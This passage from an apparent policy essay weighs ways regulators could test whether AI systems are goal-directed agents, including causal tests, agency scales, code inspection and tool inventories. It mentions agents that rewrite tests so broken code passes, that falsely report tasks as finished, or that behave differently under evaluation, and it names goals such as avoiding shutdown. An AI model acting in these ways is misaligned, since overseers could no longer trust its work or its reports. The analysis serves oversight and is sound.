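All three scores describe the same purchases. A law that applied to systems scoring above 1 per decision would cover the agent only if the tester had thought of the third goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, but concede that the type of classifier may explain the result. The experiment also provides little evidence about tests of behaviour, or about probes that use a model's activity instead of its weights. Arghal and colleagues had some success with such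 probes.

Despite their conclusion, Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if testers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A regulator could accept those terms because it needs consistent and useful results, whether or not they are objective in a deeper sense.

### Can the law fix the frame?

The natural reply to Abel and colleagues is that a legal rule can specify the frame. A machine sounds louder from one metre than from ten, for example, so noise limits specify where to put the microphone. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agents, takes the same approach. Its definition of an agent depends on choices such as what counts as outside the agent and how far ahead the observer looks. The paper treats these choices as part of specifying what is under study, and its comparisons hold only between cases that share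 them.

EU law already fixes part of a frame by determining what counts as one AI system. A company might sell an agent that delegates searching, coding and email to three others. Nannini and colleagues explain that this product could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the company places the three smaller agents on the market separately or uses them only as internal components. An authority can check this commercial fact without studying how the agents behave.

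A frame also has to be binding to settle disputes. The Act itself sets the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the threshold for companies that fine-tune someone else's model appears only in Commission guidelines, so a court could use a different criterion. If the boundary and variables for a test of agency appeared only in guidance, a company that disliked its result could challenge the frame.

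The reply works well for three of the four choices. A rule could specify that the system includes the model, its scaffold and its standing instructions, and it could list the variables to record. It could also count a system as adapting if it switches to another command within a session after learning that the first one no longer works.

Goals are the exception. A law could list the goals that worry lawmakers, such as gaining wider permissions or avoiding shutdown, and require a score for each. The results would be repeatable, but the test would miss any harmful goal that lawmakers hadn't thought of, and finding unexpected goals is one of the main reasons to use a formal test. Searching over all goals removes the need for a list but is less reliable.

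Fixing the frame also doesn't make the result relevant. A noise limit is useful because louder machines do more damage to hearing. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor MacDermott and colleagues tested whether their results predict harm from products in use, so a regulator that adopted either test could measure products consistently without knowing whether the measurement was useful.

### Practical obstacles

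The causal test needs experiments that change what a system's actions do. For a coding agent, a tester could build a copy of the developer's machine in which the delete command only hides files. The tester would need the model, the scaffold and working versions of every tool. A cooperative provider can supply much of this, but some agents find and connect to outside tools while they run. Nannini and colleagues point out that the operators of those tools fall almost entirely outside the AI Act. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a provider can't have an agreement with a supplier its agent hasn't found yet. The tester may have to imitate the outside tools, and the agent might behave differently with the imitations.

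The number of runs required is a problem for any thorough test. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same input, so each experiment must be repeated. There are also many possible sequences of tool use. Nannini and colleagues note that $k$ tools over $n$ steps allow up to $k^n$ sequences, which is a million for ten tools and six steps. Kenton and colleagues' full procedure checks pairs of variables one at a time. A modest model with ten variables and their ten mechanisms has 380 ordered pairs, so testing each pair 30 times under each of two settings would take 22,800 runs.

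An investigator with a narrower question could use far fewer runs. Suppose a coding agent has rewritten a test so that a broken program passes, and the provider calls this a random error. The investigator could run the same task 30 times under the original conditions and 30 times after the agent has learned that changing the test file has no effect on the result. If the agent rewrites the file often in the first setting and rarely in the second, the provider's explanation looks weak. Sixty runs may be enough here because the incident already suggests which goal to test for. This is probably the best use of a formal test in enforcement.

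Even a narrow test becomes difficult when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the work needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Agents that negotiate prices with each other would create the same problem.

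If a high MEG score brought extra duties, developers would also have a reason to tune their products to score low, which may be easy. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid experiments, players that made occasional random moves scored far lower than optimal players. A developer might get a similar reduction by making an agent occasionally run a pointless command, which would make the product slightly worse and no safer.

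### Substitutes that an authority could check

Researchers have proposed several methods that are easier to apply than the formal tests. Each gives up something that the formal tests measure.

| Method | What it measures | Evidence it needs | Formal property it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements and a scale | Lasting effects, goals and memory, then five abilities | Documentation, demonstrations and expert judgement | Whether behaviour would change if its effects did |
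| Compendium of metrics | Success, consistency, safety and many other aspects of performance | Repeated test runs and logs | Which goal best predicts the system's choices |
| Functional Intentionality Test | How far behaviour resembles intentional action | Test tasks and trained raters | Whether persistence serves an outcome or only follows a rule |
| Code inspection | What the code allows and how people can supervise it | Source code and settings | Whether the system pursues any goal |
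| Inventory of external actions | What the system can do, and to whom | List of tools, permissions and connections | What the system would use its tools for |

#### Bent's scale and the compendium

Bent sets three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep some record of its environment's state between interactions. Systems that qualify are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistency over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

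A chat assistant without tools fails the first requirement. The refund workflow changes its environment by issuing refunds, but it doesn't plan. A coding agent meets the first two requirements, but it may need to keep notes between tasks to meet the third. A company could therefore take a powerful agent outside the definition by deleting its notes after each session.

Bent's examples show how much the criteria depend on judgement. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, with intermediate ratings for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it stores maps and returns to its charger. A language model with tools qualifies only if its goal-directed behaviour goes "beyond simple pattern matching", and Bent gives no test for that. The causal test is meant to make this kind of distinction. Bent acknowledges that the criteria are qualitative and calls for measurable ones.

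Lassiter and Bent respond to that need with the Agent Compendium, a public collection of metrics arranged by the same five dimensions. Many would be useful to a regulator. A tool-use index, for example, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misuse, then averages the points over every opportunity to use one. Other metrics record how often an agent breaks a rule or how often a supervisor has to step in.

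The survey's main text includes neither MEG nor the causal test. The nearest substitutes are its measures of robustness, which divide an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its usual success rate. In one kind of test, the experimenter reorders the columns of a table without changing their meaning, and a robust agent behaves as before. The causal test instead checks whether behaviour changes when something relevant to the outcome changes. Tests that make a tool fail are closer to the causal test, because the agent may have to find another way to do the task. But they record only whether the agent still succeeds, and it could do so by following a backup procedure that its developers wrote in advance.

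The compendium also doesn't combine its metrics into cut-offs for Bent's three levels, so a regulator would have to set its own. It would need to combine the metrics carefully, because two agents that it might reasonably treat very differently can get the same score. For example, one risk metric multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 20 of 100 tasks scores 0.05, and so does an agent with serious violations in 5 of 100.

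#### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT), which borrows criteria that courts and philosophers use to infer intent from conduct. Raters score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The result is the average:

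$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 starts at a score of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3, and level 4 at 3.6. Higher levels require more oversight, such as approval of important actions or restricted access to tools. The evidence comes from planning exercises, tasks with several tools, and stress tests that interrupt or distract the system.

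Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate FIT with an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts, revises clauses without being asked and suggests negotiating positions. They give it a score of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve its key clauses. A score of exactly 3.0 means 15 points out of 20, so a rater who gave one point less on one dimension would have scored the assistant 2.8 and put it at level 2.

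The average can also hide differences that matter to a regulator. A system that never acts on its own initiative but gets full marks for everything else scores 3.2. That puts it at level 3, which Chiappetta and Mahari associate with self-directed behaviour. Reducing a system's foresight lowers its score, even though a system that anticipates fewer consequences may be more dangerous. The five separate scores would be a better guide, and Chiappetta and Mahari use them this way when they suggest limiting long tasks for a system that is persistent but has little foresight.

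FIT and some other proposals give a lot of weight to persistence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) starts from three dimensions, including the rigidity of a system's preferences and the persistence of its goals. But a system can persist because it is pursuing an outcome or because it is following a fixed rule. A program that retries a failed payment every hour, whatever happens, is extremely persistent, but it is following a fixed rule. The causal test can separate the two cases by changing what the action achieves.

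A law couldn't yet rely on FIT, which Chiappetta and Mahari call a proposal and not a validated benchmark. They haven't established how well raters agree, their cut-offs are provisional, and they recognise that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

#### Code inspection

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores systems without running them. The paper applies its method to AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rates five attributes on a three-level scale. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take, and whether it runs in a protected environment. The other three concern oversight: whether the code fixes or limits the interactions between agents, when the system consults a person, and what a person can see of its work.

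A regulator could find much of the evidence by inspecting a few settings in a system's code. One AutoGen setting, for instance, determines whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only about when to stop. Inspecting the code would distinguish the two test systems that differ only in whether a developer approves each command. It also takes little effort and can't cause harm during the test. Code inspection shows how much independence the software allows, whereas Anthropic's study of tool calls recorded how much people gave agents in practice.

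Three researchers rated ten applications. They placed eight at the highest level for actions, usually because the system could run any code, and seven at the highest level for operating without human input. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.67 for how the agents interact but only 0.30 for the actions a system can take. Those actions are hard to find in the code because developers can add their own tools or a second framework. A regulator would probably care most about what actions a system can take, so the low agreement on them is a serious weakness.

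Settings can also be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for input may still continue after a delay if its developer has set an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that consults the user while others run commands unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses behaviour that emerges only in use. If a company replaced the model with a much more capable one and left the rest of the code alone, the ratings wouldn't change. The method also doesn't assess goals, so a program that ran random commands without supervision could get the highest ratings.

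#### An inventory of external actions

Nannini and colleagues would have providers list every external action an agent can perform, the data it can reach or generate, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. The provider then asks four questions about each tool:

1. Does it process personal data?
2. Does it work with a connected product or a related service?
3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
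4. Does it operate in a regulated sector?

The answers show which laws apply. In the refund workflow, the tool that looks up orders handles personal data, and the payment tool falls under the rules on payment services. Nobody has to decide whether the workflow is an agent. Nannini and colleagues also suggest that one inventory might work under the laws of several countries, since it starts from what the product does. This is the most practical of the five methods for an authority that needs to know which duties apply.

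The inventory works best when each tool does one thing. A coding agent's shell is a single entry, but it can read files, send data, install programs and delete a database. For such an agent, the inventory is informative only if it also covers permissions, such as which folders the agent can change and which networks it can reach. A list of actions may also be too coarse for deciding on oversight. Nannini and colleagues compare a routine low-value payment with a large one close to a sanctions-screening threshold. Both use the same tool, but the large payment deserves much more scrutiny.

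The inventory shows what an agent can do but not what it is trying to achieve. Two coding agents with identical permissions would have identical inventories, even if one repaired programs and the other rewrote the tests. An inventory can also go out of date as soon as an agent connects to a new tool. Logs can help keep it current, but Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they hadn't. An authority checking a refund agent would therefore need the bank's record of the payment as well as the agent's report.
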